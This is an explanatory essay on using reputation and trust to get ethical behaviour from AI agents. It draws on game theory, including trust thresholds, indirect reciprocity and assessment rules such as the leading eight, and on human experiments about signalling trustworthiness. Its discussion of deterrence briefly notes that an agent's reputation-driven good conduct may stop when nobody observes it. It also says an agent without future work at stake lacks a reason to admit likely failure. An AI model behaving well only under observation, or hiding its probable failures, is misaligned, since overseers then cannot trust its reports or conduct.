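# Reputation and trust as a basis for ethical behaviour in AI agents

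## What are trust and reputation, and why base machine ethics on them?

Communities get good conduct from their members partly through reputation. People watch what someone does, tell others about it, and then deal with that person again or stay away. Several researchers have proposed getting good conduct from AI agents in a similar way. An AI agent is an AI model together with the software, instructions, memory and tools that let it act, for instance by writing code, sending messages or moving money. It acts on behalf of a principal, which may be a person or an organisation. Most of the concepts come from philosophers, economists and sociologists, who studied trust among people long before anyone applied the idea to software.

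Trust is accepting a risk of loss in the expectation that another party will act well. Trustworthiness is the disposition to act well when trusted, whether or not anyone is watching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, an attitude one person holds towards another, from trustworthiness, a property the other person may or may not have. Reputation is what third parties in a community believe about a party's likely conduct, based on its reported past actions.

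Suppose a small firm wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. Forty other firms have used a certain agent and all report correct payments, made on time, so its reputation is excellent. But the agent is not trustworthy for this job, because it pays whatever sum appears on any well-formatted invoice. The reports don't reveal this because none of the forty firms has yet received a forged one. The owner reads the reports and gives the agent access to the bank account. Her trust is justified, because her evidence is good, but it is misplaced. A second agent is trustworthy because it checks every invoice against the purchase order, but it came out last week, so it has no reputation and nobody trusts it.

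Some philosophers would object to the word "trust" in this story. On one influential view, trust exists only where betrayal is possible, so people rely on alarm clocks without trusting them, because a broken clock can disappoint them but not betray them. Other philosophers hold what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls risk-assessment views, on which trusting someone means judging the risk of relying on them to be low, whatever their reasons for behaving well. Tavani (2015), in *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics*, argues that people can trust artificial agents, at levels that vary with the agent's autonomy, the person's exposure to harm, and whether the two interact directly. The risk-assessment sense is enough for a firm deciding about its invoices, but the firm also needs the philosophers' point that, beyond some amount, the more it monitors and constrains the agent,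 the less it is trusting it, since an owner who approves each payment by hand accepts very little risk.

### When trusting pays

The delegator is whoever decides whether to entrust a task to an agent. James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (1981/82), treated that decision as a bet with three quantities in it. Let G be what the delegator gains if the agent acts well, L what she loses if it doesn't, and P the probability that it acts well. Trusting has an expected value of P × G − (1 − P) × L. That is positive when P/(1 − P) is greater than L/G, or, rearranged, when

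P > L/(G + L).

Suppose the invoice agent saves the firm 20 pounds on each batch it handles properly, and a bad batch costs the firm 180. The threshold is then 180/200, or 0.9. An agent with a 95% chance of handling a batch properly saves the firm 10 pounds a batch on average, but one with an 85% chance costs it 10 pounds a batch on average. The threshold rises with the possible loss. If the bank caps payments so that the worst loss is 20 pounds, a probability just over 0.5 is enough. If the loss could reach 1,980 pounds, the probability must exceed 0.99. The same record can therefore justify trust in one task and not in another. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) similarly call for stricter controls on irreversible tasks, such as a financial trade or the deletion of a database.

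*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) applies the same rule to AI agents in different notation. A user can do a task herself at an effort e, or pay an agent a smaller fee c to try it, and success is worth r. She should delegate when the agent's chance of success exceeds 1 − (e − c)/r. Compared with doing the task herself, she gains e − c if the agent succeeds, which is Coleman's G, and loses r − (e − c) if it fails, which is his L. G and L add up to r. With r = 200, e = 30 and c = 10, the threshold is again 0.9.

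The formula assumes the delegator is neutral about risk itself, and it leaves out cases where trusting someone changes them. Parents who expect trouble sometimes still lend a teenager the car, hoping that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. Trusting someone below the threshold can make sense if it raises P later.

P is usually the hardest of the three numbers to know. Coleman's main example is a Norwegian shipowner who telephoned the London merchant bank Hambros on a Friday afternoon and asked for £200,000 within half an hour, because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without payment. The manager arranged it in minutes, with no contract. He knew exactly what the bank could lose and had a rough idea of the future business it could gain. To estimate the probability of repayment, he relied on what he had learned about people in his territory. Coleman says such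 information is used to move the estimate of P as far as possible from the point of indifference, in either direction. The Amsterdam bank knew little about the shipowner and paid out because it trusted Hambros.

### Two games

Researchers study these decisions with simple games. In the trust game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995, one player receives some money and chooses how much of it to send to an anonymous second player. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, often by three, and the second player decides how much to return. If the first player sends 10, the second receives 30 and may return 15, which leaves both better off, or may keep all 30.

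Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023), in *Towards Machines that Trust*, worked out when sending money pays. If the second player returns a share α with probability p and otherwise returns nothing, and the multiplier is K, the first player should send everything when α × p × K is greater than 1 and nothing when it is less. This is Coleman's threshold again, because each pound sent risks a loss of 1 for a gain of αK − 1, so p has to exceed 1/(αK). They then had a learning program play the first player's part for 20,000 rounds with a multiplier of three. The program learned to send nothing to a partner who returned half the money half of the time, and to send everything to one who returned all of it half of the time. In this game, a payoff and a history were enough to produce trusting behaviour, without any moral views about the partner.

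In the donation game, which is even simpler, one player may give up an amount c so that another receives a larger amount b. With c = 1 and b = 3, two players who each give to the other end up 2 ahead, but a player who receives without giving ends up 3 ahead, so in a single round nobody has a selfish reason to give. A selfish reason can only come from later rounds, when the same partner, or a third player who has heard about the gift, may give something in return. Helping those who are known to have helped others is called indirect reciprocity, and the donation game is the standard model for studying it.

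### From ethics to trust, and on to robots

Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines whose own decisions stay within moral limits. Its usual bases are written rules, calculated consequences and learned human judgements. The roboticist Ron Arkin proposed a rule-based "ethical governor" that would stop an armed robot from firing when the laws of war forbid it. Rules are quick to apply and easy to explain, but they have exceptions, and a robot may be unable to recognise what they apply to, such as a non-combatant. A machine that calculates consequences gives each possible outcome a value and picks the action with the best expected result. This is hard to do quickly. In medicine, setting up one such decision properly requires listing the outcomes, searching the literature for their probabilities and interviewing the patient at length. In the third approach, the machine learns from decisions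 that people have made or judged, either by inferring what those people value or by storing examples.

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, wants to use parts of all of these. In *How Can We Trust a Robot?* (2018) he sketches a robot that stores cases, each containing a situation, an action, the resulting situation, and a moral evaluation of the whole. When something urgent happens, the robot matches it against stored cases and acts. Afterwards it works through the consequences and adds a new case, and over a longer time it condenses clusters of similar cases into rules. Kuipers is unusual in how he explains the purpose of this design.

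Kuipers explains morality by starting from a society's need for resources. People who cooperate produce far more than the same people working separately, for example by dividing labour and sharing costs. But cooperation exposes each partner to the others, who may take more than their share or contribute less, and people accept that risk only if they trust one another. A society that wants cooperation therefore has to encourage trustworthy behaviour, which it does through morality, laws and conventions. This reverses the ordinary view that ethics comes first and people can be relied on because they are good. Kuipers uses driving as an example. If everyone could drive anywhere on the road, everyone would have to drive slowly, and there would still be crashes. When people can count on each other to keep to one side, everyone travels faster and more safely. Trust that strangers will not rob or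 kill works the same way on a larger scale, since people can spend less on guarding themselves.

The last step extends the argument to machines such as self-driving cars and care robots, which make their own decisions among people and so can exploit the same vulnerabilities. They therefore have to follow a society's norms and earn its trust by consistently showing that they do. A robot that can't will lose access to the roles it was built for. This can work even if the robot isn't a moral agent in any deep sense. But Kuipers admits that for now only the designer, manufacturer or owner cares about losing access, so any pressure to be trustworthy reaches the robot through people.

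Some evidence links ethics to cooperation. In his later essay, *Trust and Cooperation* (2022), Kuipers cites work by Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues, who searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping kin, returning favours and dividing things fairly. Wherever the records included a moral judgement of such behaviour, it was favourable. Curry's group also argued that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. The philosopher Allen Buchanan rejects this stronger claim, and critics point to moral rules about sex or the treatment of the dead that seem to have little to do with cooperation. Kuipers takes the weaker position that supporting trust is one function of ethics among others. On this view, a robot could earn everyone's trust as a partner and still fall short morally.

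The argument gives a society a reason to want trustworthy robots, but it doesn't give people a practical way to identify them. A person can't inspect a robot's disposition, and if she has never met the robot, she has to rely on what other people report. Reputation is supposed to provide that information.

### Kuipers's warning about simple models

The 2022 essay also warns about agents that reason well from a poor model of the world. No decision-maker can reason about everything, so each uses a model that leaves most things out, and decisions go wrong when something omitted matters. Kuipers mentions an insurer that used the cost of treatment as a proxy for the severity of disease. Minority patients had historically received less treatment for the same illness, so the model underestimated the severity of their illnesses.

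Kuipers illustrates trust with the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police hold two partners in crime separately, and each can stay silent or testify against the other. Years in prison are shown below as negative numbers. Testifying saves a prisoner one year whatever the partner does, so if both minimise their own sentences, both testify and serve three years each instead of the one year each they would have served if both had stayed silent. Kuipers then adds a term for demonstrated trustworthiness, worth +1 to a player who stays silent and −1 to a player who testifies.

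| What the two do | Years only (you, partner) | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| You stay silent, partner testifies | −4, 0 | −3, −1 |
| You testify, partner stays silent | 0, −4 | −1, −3 |
| Both testify | −3, −3 | −4, −4 |

Now silence is the better choice whatever the other prisoner does. Kuipers accepts the objection that this is no longer the Prisoner's Dilemma. He thinks a model that recommends something obviously worse than the alternatives is probably wrong. He fears that agents using the first set of payoffs would exploit anyone who trusted them, and that enough of these agents would make people less willing to cooperate at all.

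This repair works simply because the added term is big enough. Testifying gains a prisoner one year, so the term has to be worth more than half a year both as a reward for silence and as a penalty for testifying. At 0.4, both prisoners go back to testifying. Kuipers wants designers to make trustworthiness part of what the agent values. Other people can also supply the term by refusing to deal with known cheats. Kuipers notes that an exploiter with a bad reputation gets fewer offers of cooperation, but the size of that penalty depends on the chance of being found out and the value of the lost offers.

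### What reputation might do

A reputation could help by predicting an agent's conduct, deterring bad conduct, and teaching the agent what a community expects. It can succeed at one of these and fail at another, so each needs its own evidence.

When reputation serves as a predictor, the delegator uses it to estimate P. This requires only that future conduct resemble past conduct and that the reports be accurate. The agent doesn't have to know that it has a reputation. People learn which brands of alarm clock are reliable in the same way. The forty reports on the invoice agent were a good guide to how it would handle ordinary invoices, but they were no help in predicting how it would handle forged ones.

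Deterrence works only on an agent that considers how it will be treated later. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 survey of research on cooperation among people and machines, lists reputation among the ways a party can commit itself, because reputation is a valuable asset that serves as collateral even in an encounter with someone the party will never meet again. The agent in Arghal and colleagues' model also stakes its reputation. It collects its fee whenever the user delegates, whether or not the task succeeds, so its only reason to admit that it will probably fail is that it could lose later work if it does. An agent with no later work to lose would not have this reason. Good conduct motivated by reputation also falls short of trustworthiness as defined above, because it may stop when nobody is observing the agent.

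Teaching is the use closest to what Kuipers has in mind when he describes agents explaining themselves to one another. If one agent acts well and explains why, an observer can learn from it. If it acts badly, the observer can correct it, or at least take it as an example of what to avoid. A community's praise and blame would supply the evaluation attached to each action in his stored cases. A bare score is poorly suited to this, because an agent that drops from 4.8 stars to 4.6 learns that somebody was displeased, but not which action displeased them or why. The judgements must also be worth learning. Raters can only judge what they have seen, so the forty satisfied firms could teach the invoice agent a good deal about punctuality but nothing about forgery.

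## How does reputation keep strangers cooperating?

In the donation game, a donor who helps someone she will never meet again can receive help in return only from third parties, through indirect reciprocity. The biologist Robert Trivers mentioned this possibility in 1971. Richard Alexander, who coined the term, later argued that moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, showed that indirect reciprocity can emerge among players who compete for their own gain.

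In one set of simulations, each player has an image score that starts at 0 and is visible to everyone. The computer repeatedly picks a donor and a recipient at random. The donor gains a point for helping and loses one for refusing. Each player has a fixed threshold and helps anyone whose score is at or above it, so players with a very low threshold help everybody and those with a very high one help nobody. At the end of a generation, players leave offspring in proportion to their total payoff, and the offspring inherit the threshold but not the score. One run began with 100 players and a random spread of thresholds, and each act of help gave the recipient ten times the payoff the donor lost. After 166 generations every player had a threshold of 0, and so helped anyone whose score wasn't negative. Players averaged 2.5 encounters in a lifetime and almost never met the same partner twice, so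 direct repayment can't explain the result.

Reputation keeps strangers cooperating only if they consider other people's records as well as their own. A good record brings no advantage if nobody turns away people with bad ones. When Nowak and Sigmund simulated players who looked only at their own record, donors helped in fewer than one encounter in a thousand.

In another version, players looked at both scores. The most common strategy was to help until one's own score reached 1 when everyone could see every act, and until it reached 4 when only some players saw each act. The threshold was higher in the second case because players whose help often goes unseen have to help more to be sure of a good reputation.

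### How far must the news travel?

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) derives how well known reputations have to be to sustain cooperation. Suppose a community consists of discriminators, who help everyone except people they know to be defectors. Defectors never help. Let q be the probability that a player knows a partner's reputation, and suppose both players in each meeting have a chance to help.

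When two discriminators meet, each pays c and receives b, so each earns b − c. A defector pays nothing, and receives b whenever the discriminator doesn't know about him, so he earns b(1 − q) on average. The discriminators do better when

b − c > b(1 − q),

which simplifies to

q > c/b.

With c = 1 and b = 4, a discriminator earns 3 per meeting. A defector earns 3.6 if only 10% of partners know about him, but 2 if half of them do. He earns more than a discriminator until 25% of partners know. When favours take more from the giver, more partners have to know, so if c rises to 3, q has to exceed 0.75. This formula gives the share of a community that has to be informed before being trustworthy earns more than cheating, whereas Coleman's gave the confidence that a single delegator needs before trusting someone.

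The condition is necessary for cooperation but doesn't guarantee it. A lone discriminator among defectors does worse than they do, because she helps every defector she hasn't heard about. With c = 1, b = 4 and q = 0.5, Nowak's payoffs imply that discriminators do better than defectors only if they make up more than a third of the population.

Cooperation also requires people to interact for enough rounds. In the 1998 model, everyone starts with a good reputation, so a defector does well until somebody sees him refuse to help. Nowak and Sigmund found that the average number of rounds in a lifetime must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With the same costs and benefits, that threshold is 1.7 rounds when everyone knows everyone's reputation (q = 1), 3 when q is 0.5, and 11 when q is 0.3.

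The probability of knowing another person's reputation, q, is harder to keep high in larger groups. In one set of simulations, about ten players saw each encounter regardless of group size. Cooperative strategies made up on average 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Word of mouth has the same problem in a city, and a marketplace that publishes every seller's record can be seen as a way of raising q among traders who don't know one another. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) examines the same weakness in a model where observers see a donor's action only some of the time.

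Even when cooperation wins, it may not last. Once every player is helping, those who help unconditionally do just as well as the discriminators, and their numbers can grow by chance. If they become common enough, defectors can exploit them and take over, until discriminators recover and the cycle starts again. Nowak and Sigmund found that in some versions of the model, defectors succeed only if they appear rarely. When they appear often, they remove the unconditional helpers before there are too many of them, which leaves a population that is harder to exploit.

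### The trouble with refusing a cheat

Image scoring has a more basic flaw, which Nowak and Sigmund noted themselves. A discriminator who refuses to help a known cheat loses a point, just as she would for refusing an honest person.

Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, provide a formula that shows how serious it is. They assume that everyone shares the same opinion of each player. A donor should then help when

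(the increase in her chance of a good name) × (the long-run value of a good name) > c.

If people help only those with good names, and observers ignore a donor's past when judging her, a good name is worth exactly b in the long run, where b is the benefit of being helped. Under image scoring, a donor earns a good name by helping anyone, including a cheat. If b = 4 and the donor gives up c = 1 by helping, a selfish donor should therefore help a cheat as readily as anyone else. But if everyone reasons this way, nobody refuses cheats, and people no longer have a reason not to cheat.

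Mistakes do further damage, because someone who means to help but fails gets a bad name. The next donor refuses him and gets a bad name too, and so does whoever refuses that donor. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* credits several later theorists with showing that image scoring can't keep cooperation stable once such errors occur.

The remedy is to consider whom the donor refused. The economist Robert Sugden had already proposed a rule that does this, called standing, in 1986. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it by refusing someone who is also in good standing, so a donor can refuse a cheat without losing it. A version called simple standing treats every other action as good. Stern judging, as Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) define it in *Stern-Judging*, is stricter. A donor earns a good name by helping a good person or refusing a bad one, and a bad name by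 refusing a good person or helping a bad one.

Suppose five neighbours start with good reputations, and each knows what the others do. Ben refuses to help Ana, so Carl refuses to help Ben. Dina meets Carl and helps him only if his reputation is good. Emil feels sorry for Ben and helps him anyway. Finally, Ben changes his mind and helps Ana.

| Move | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
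|---|---|---|---|
| Ben refuses Ana | Ben becomes bad | Ben becomes bad | Ben becomes bad |
| Carl refuses Ben | Carl becomes bad | Carl stays good | Carl stays good |
| Dina meets Carl | She refuses and becomes bad | She helps and stays good | She helps and stays good |
| Emil helps Ben | Emil stays good | Emil stays good | Emil becomes bad |
| Ben helps Ana | Ben becomes good | Ben becomes good | Ben becomes good |

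Under image scoring, Ben ends with a good reputation, while Carl, who refused to support him, and Dina, who had nothing to do with the quarrel, end with bad ones. Under simple standing, everyone ends with a good reputation. Under stern judging, only Emil ends with a bad one, because he was kind to a cheat. Whether that is a fault depends on the rule's purpose. The rule discourages people from supporting cheats, but many people would call Emil the best of the five.

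In Glynatsi and colleagues' formula, helping a cheat does not improve a donor's reputation under simple standing and damages it under stern judging, so a selfish donor refuses. Both rules also tolerate a lot of error if everyone shares the same opinions. If the community gives the wrong verdict with probability μ, helping a good person benefits the donor as long as (1 − 2μ)b is greater than c. With b = 4 and c = 1, the rules stay stable as long as fewer than 37.5% of verdicts are wrong.

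### The leading eight

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa, in papers of 2004 and 2006, searched for every rule of this type that sustains cooperation. Observers in their model could consider the donor's action, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own previous reputation. That gives eight situations to judge as good or bad, which allows 256 assessment rules. Combined with 16 ways of deciding whom to help, these make 4,096 possibilities. Eight of them keep nearly everyone cooperating and resist invasion by any rare alternative, and researchers call them the leading eight.

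Under all eight, people with good names help each other and keep their good names by doing so. Anyone who refuses to help a good person gets a bad name. A good person can refuse to help a bad one and keep their good name, which image scoring doesn't allow. A person with a bad name can regain a good one by helping a good person, as Ben did.

The eight rules differ in only three cases, all involving a recipient with a bad reputation: whether a good person who helps him stays good, whether a bad person who helps him becomes good, and whether a bad person who refuses to help him becomes good. There are eight rules because each of the three questions has two possible answers.

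Glynatsi and colleagues say that human behaviour largely fits the shared principles, though the evidence is mixed on whether people excuse a refusal to help someone with a bad reputation. If they don't, real communities are closer to image scoring than those principles imply.

A community might also want to fine cheats or harm them in some other way, even though whoever does it loses something by doing so. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity provides a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, added this option to the model and found that it seldom leaves the population better off than withholding help from defectors. A donor who punishes gives up some of her own payoff, when she could have kept c by refusing to help.

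### When opinions differ

The case for the leading eight depends on everyone agreeing about who is good. In Ohtsuki and Iwasa's model, one observer watches each encounter and tells everybody else, so they all share even the observer's mistakes. Real people form their own opinions from what they happen to see, and they sometimes see it wrongly.

Suppose that, in a group of five neighbours, Ana helps Ben but Carl thinks she refused. Carl now believes Ana is bad, while everyone else believes she is good. When Carl next meets Ana, he refuses to help her and thinks he is right to. The others see him refuse a good person, so they judge him to be bad. Dina then refuses to help Carl. Most of the neighbours approve, but Carl thinks she has wronged a good person, so he judges her to be bad too. Because of one misperception, the neighbours now disagree about Ana, Carl and Dina, even though all five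 apply the same rule.

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated what this does to each of the leading eight. Each of the 50 players kept a private list of who was good and who was bad. Bystanders saw 90% of encounters and misread the action in 5% of those they saw. Players could follow the rule under test, help everyone or help no one, and they tended to copy whoever was doing well. The simulations used b = 5 and c = 1. The table gives each rule's answers in the three disputed cases, then the share of time players followed the rule.

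| Rule | Good person helps a bad one | Bad person helps a bad one | Bad person refuses a bad one | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | good | good | bad | 30.0% |
| L2, consistent standing | bad | good | bad | 89.1% |
| L3, simple standing | good | good | good | 0.5% |
| L4 | good | bad | good | 0.1% |
| L5 | bad | good | good | 0.5% |
| L6, stern judging | bad | bad | good | 0.0% |
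| L7, staying | good | bad | bad | 24.4% |
| L8, judging | bad | bad | bad | 50.0% |

The four rules that almost disappeared are the ones that give a bad person a good name for refusing to help another bad person. A defector can therefore earn a good name just by meeting other defectors and refusing them as usual. When Hilbe and colleagues mixed defectors and unconditional helpers with followers of these four rules, the followers thought well of between 31% and 50% of the defectors. Stern judging did worst, because opinions under it became random. The 50% for judging is misleading, since its followers came to regard everyone as bad and never helped anybody.

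Only consistent standing competed successfully with both rivals, but the cooperation rate in those populations rarely exceeded 65%. Even when every bystander saw every encounter, cooperation among followers of consistent standing fell below 70% once the error rate passed 5%. Stern judging can withstand a much higher error rate when everyone makes the same mistakes. Errors do damage mainly by causing disagreement, which a community can reduce without making anyone's observations more accurate.

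Later researchers have tried several repairs, most obviously forgiveness. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares two kinds. Judging people more kindly than the rule requires adds to the confusion and lets defectors in. Occasionally helping someone with a bad reputation does some good under a few of the rules but doesn't restore full cooperation.

Finer scores look more promising. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, players keep a running score for each person instead of judging them good or bad, and help those whose score is above a threshold. If Carl has seen Ana help six times and then mistakenly thinks she refused once, his score for her drops only slightly. He still helps her at their next meeting, so his mistake doesn't spread. This method resembles Nowak and Sigmund's original score,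 except that an observer can take the recipient's reputation into account when adding or subtracting a point.

A third possibility is to let people share and discuss what they know. The players in Hilbe and colleagues' model never do this, but the paper suggests that rules which fail under private information may work when people communicate.

### What people do

Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through Image Scoring in Humans*, tested the prediction that people help those who have helped others, using students playing for real money. In each round, one student could give up a small sum so that another received a larger one. The students knew they would never meet the same person with the roles reversed, which ruled out direct repayment. Donors could see whether the recipient had given to others in earlier rounds, and they gave more often to those who had.

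The finding that people help those who help others has held up well, and *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (2015) cites 16 studies for it. The finding doesn't establish which assessment rule people use. A donor who rewards generosity could be following image scoring or any of the leading eight rules, or guessing at the recipient's motives. The rules differ mainly in how they treat someone who refused to help a cheat, and people seem to vary on this. Hilbe and colleagues point to experiments in which some participants never gave, some always gave, and others used more elaborate rules.

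Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues (2007) added gossip to a similar giving game in *Gossip as an Alternative for Direct Observation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*. Gossip here means reports about an absent party's conduct that reach people who did not see it. Participants wrote short comments about one another, which later donors could read. They wrote more favourably about generous players than about mean ones, and donors gave more after reading favourable comments.

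In another part of the experiment, donors saw the recipient's actual decisions along with a comment about them. The comment added no new information, but it still changed how often donors gave. A shared comment can therefore help with the problem of private opinions, by leading people to agree after they have drawn different conclusions from the same facts. But a false comment can do harm even when people can see the true record.

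Trading sites give strangers a numerical reputation. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured the value of a good one. An established dealer with an excellent record sold matched lots of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and some under new names he created for the experiment. The goods and the seller were the same, so any difference in price came from the record. Buyers were willing to pay the established name 8.1% more.

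On a 50-dollar lot, that premium is about 4 dollars. If a seller keeps both a buyer's 50 dollars and the postcards, then has to start again under a new name, he would have to make 13 more sales at the lower price before the cheating cost him more than it gained. This leaves aside refunds, suspension and the law. A premium of this size could restrain a dealer who expects to trade for years, but it gives someone who is about to leave very little reason to be honest.

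In a second part of the study, the researchers compared new sellers who had one or two negative ratings with new sellers who had none, but found no difference in what buyers would pay. Perhaps buyers already expected little of newcomers, or didn't look closely. Whatever the reason, negative ratings don't deter sellers from behaving badly if buyers ignore them. Ratings on such sites are also often inflated, which makes negative ones harder to find.

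Buyers on eBay may favour reputable sellers only because they want their postcards to arrive. In *Indirect Reciprocity; a Field Experiment*, Van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016) studied an online community whose members do each other free favours, which is closer to the donation game. They created member profiles that were identical except for their history and sent requests to members around the world. Members were more likely to help if the profile showed that its owner had provided the service to others. Members who helped gained nothing from the applicant, so this is better evidence than the eBay prices that people outside the laboratory reward generosity to third parties.

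Reputation systems don't always lead to equal treatment. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) mentions Airbnb, where hosts have accepted guests with distinctively African American names less often, even though the site displays ratings for hosts and guests. In the paper's model, a population is split into a majority and a minority, and observers may judge dealings within a group by one rule and dealings between groups by another. If the majority refuses to help, the minority can't sustain cooperation even among its own members, but a minority's refusal doesn't have the same effect on the majority. Some pairs of rules produce plenty of cooperation that mostly benefits one group.

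Smit and Santos then replaced the fixed strategies with learning programs, much simpler than language models, that adjusted their behaviour according to what they gained or lost. Fewer pairs of rules now led to cooperation that was fair to both groups. When the benefit of helping was low, the programs reached such cooperation only if some of them were cooperating from the start.

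## How do people judge character from what others do?

The assessment rules of the donation game judge an action without considering the motive behind it, whereas people usually consider motive too. A colleague who stays late to help a new recruit may be kind, or she may want to impress a manager who is still in the office. Observers can't see motives, so they infer them from actions and use them to predict how a person will behave in situations where nobody has seen that person yet.

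Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the size of the revision:

odds after the act = odds before the act × (chance that a trustworthy person would do it / chance that an untrustworthy person would do it).

Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 50% chance that her new lodger is trustworthy, or odds of 1 to 1. She gives him 20 pounds too much in change, and he hands it back. If 80% of trustworthy people and 40% of untrustworthy people would return the money, a trustworthy person is twice as likely to return it. The odds become 2 to 1, and Nadia's belief rises to 67%. If he does three more things that are equally strong evidence and independent of each other and the first, each doubles the odds again, raising her belief to 80%, then 89%, then 94%.

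How much a report should change the odds that an agent is careful depends only on how many times more likely the report is if the agent is careful than if it is careless. Careful and careless invoice agents both pay genuine invoices correctly, so the forty firms' reports leave the odds unchanged.

### Costly and unrewarded acts

Suppose a landlady, Nadia, thinks a new lodger is 50% likely to be trustworthy. If 99% of trustworthy lodgers and 95% of untrustworthy ones say good morning, a greeting raises her estimate to only 51%, but the lack of one lowers it to 17%. Easy public acts are informative mainly when someone omits them. Suppose instead she learns by chance that he spends his Saturdays driving a sick neighbour to hospital and has told nobody. If 30% of trustworthy people and 5% of untrustworthy people would do this, her estimate rises from 50% to 86%.

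A good act is weaker evidence of good character when it brings a reward or has an audience, because an untrustworthy person then also has a reason to do it. A sacrifice makes the act stronger evidence if it deters untrustworthy people more than trustworthy ones, but makes no difference if it deters both equally. Observers seldom hear about private acts, and someone who arranges for her secret kindness to become known has an audience too.

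*Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2014) compares generosity with and without a possible ulterior motive. Subjects played a dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other has to accept the division, followed by a trust game. Only some subjects knew from the start that their division might affect whether others trusted them later. A generous division won more trust when the truster could be sure that it was real and made without this knowledge than when it might have been strategic or a lie. Among subjects who could say whatever they liked about their earlier choice, the ungenerous ones lied about it and then proved untrustworthy.

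### Punishing on someone else's behalf

Someone who punishes a stranger's selfishness gives something up for no obvious benefit. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) explains this as a way of showing observers that she isn't selfish herself. For this to work, punishing must on balance be less of a burden for trustworthy people, and Jordan and colleagues give two reasons why it might be. Whatever makes honesty worthwhile for someone, such as an institution that rewards cooperation, also tends to reward her for protecting others. Trustworthy people also attract more partners, who may shield them from retaliation.

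Their condition for trusting a punisher amounts to Bayes' rule combined with Coleman's threshold. Let P be the observer's initial belief that the other person is trustworthy, G and L the gain and loss from trusting, and R the number of times likelier a trustworthy person is to find punishing cheap enough to be worthwhile. The observer should trust a punisher when

R × P/(1 − P) > L/G.

If she starts at 50% and could lose twice as much as she could gain, R has to exceed 2. Nadia, who reached 67% after her lodger returned the money, would be indifferent about taking a bet on those terms.

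Jordan and colleagues tested the idea on about 1,200 pairs of people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One member of each pair first played a game with other people. Depending on the condition, she could share money, pay to punish someone who had refused to share, or do both in separate rounds. Her partner then decided how much to send her in a trust game, and could base the amount on what she had done.

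When punishing was the only option, 41% of those who could punish did so. Partners sent punishers 16 percentage points more of their money than non-punishers. Punishers also returned 8 points more, so the extra trust was deserved. When people could help as well, only 30% punished, partners sent punishers just 4 points more, and punishers were no more trustworthy than anyone else. Helping was a much better sign of trustworthiness. When helping was the only option, partners sent helpers 39 points more and helpers returned 25 points more, and these figures barely changed when punishing was also possible.

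Fear of retaliation does not seem to explain why partners favoured punishers. The recipient in a trust game has no way to retaliate. Jordan and colleagues tested the explanation further in another experiment, where some participants played an ultimatum game instead. In that game the recipient can retaliate by rejecting an offer, which leaves both players with nothing. Punishers had an advantage of only 3 points there, compared with 16 in the trust game.

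Later experiments also indicate that punishing is more ambiguous than helping. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* reports that people invested more in both when someone would observe them, but the effect was stronger for helping. In *Why we don't always punish*, 82% of participants preferred bystanders who compensated the victim. Payment makes a punisher's motive even harder to judge. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that when third parties earned money by punishing, the people they punished contributed less to others. A possible explanation, by Bayes' rule, is that punishment is weaker evidence of concern for the victim when someone without that concern may still punish for a fee.

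### Helping without checking the price

A friend who asks how long a favour will take before agreeing to it reveals that she would refuse if it took too long. In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016), Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues tested whether people avoid calculating in this way in order to look trustworthy. One experiment recorded whether participants chose to find out the exact cost of cooperating before they decided, and the other recorded how long they spent considering it. Participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they made the decision. Observers expected those who did so to be more trustworthy than people who cooperated after calculating, and they were.

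Suppose a trustworthy person helps however large the sacrifice, and an untrustworthy one helps only when the sacrifice is small. If both check first and see that it is small, both help, and an observer can't tell them apart. If someone helps without checking, the observer has a reason to think she would have helped even if the sacrifice had been large. But people helped without checking more often when they had an audience, so some of them can do it for show, and the more of them do, the less an observer can conclude from it.

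The finding has also had mixed results in replications. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated one result from each of 26 studies, with samples averaging 3.5 times the original size, and 54% of the results replicated. FORRT's atlas entry for *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* lists that paper among the failures, though the project tested only one of its results. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, again found that people who helped without checking the personal cost were more trustworthy. They found mixed evidence that observers trusted these helpers more, and punishers who didn't check the cost were no more trustworthy than those who did.

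### Refusing to sacrifice one person for several

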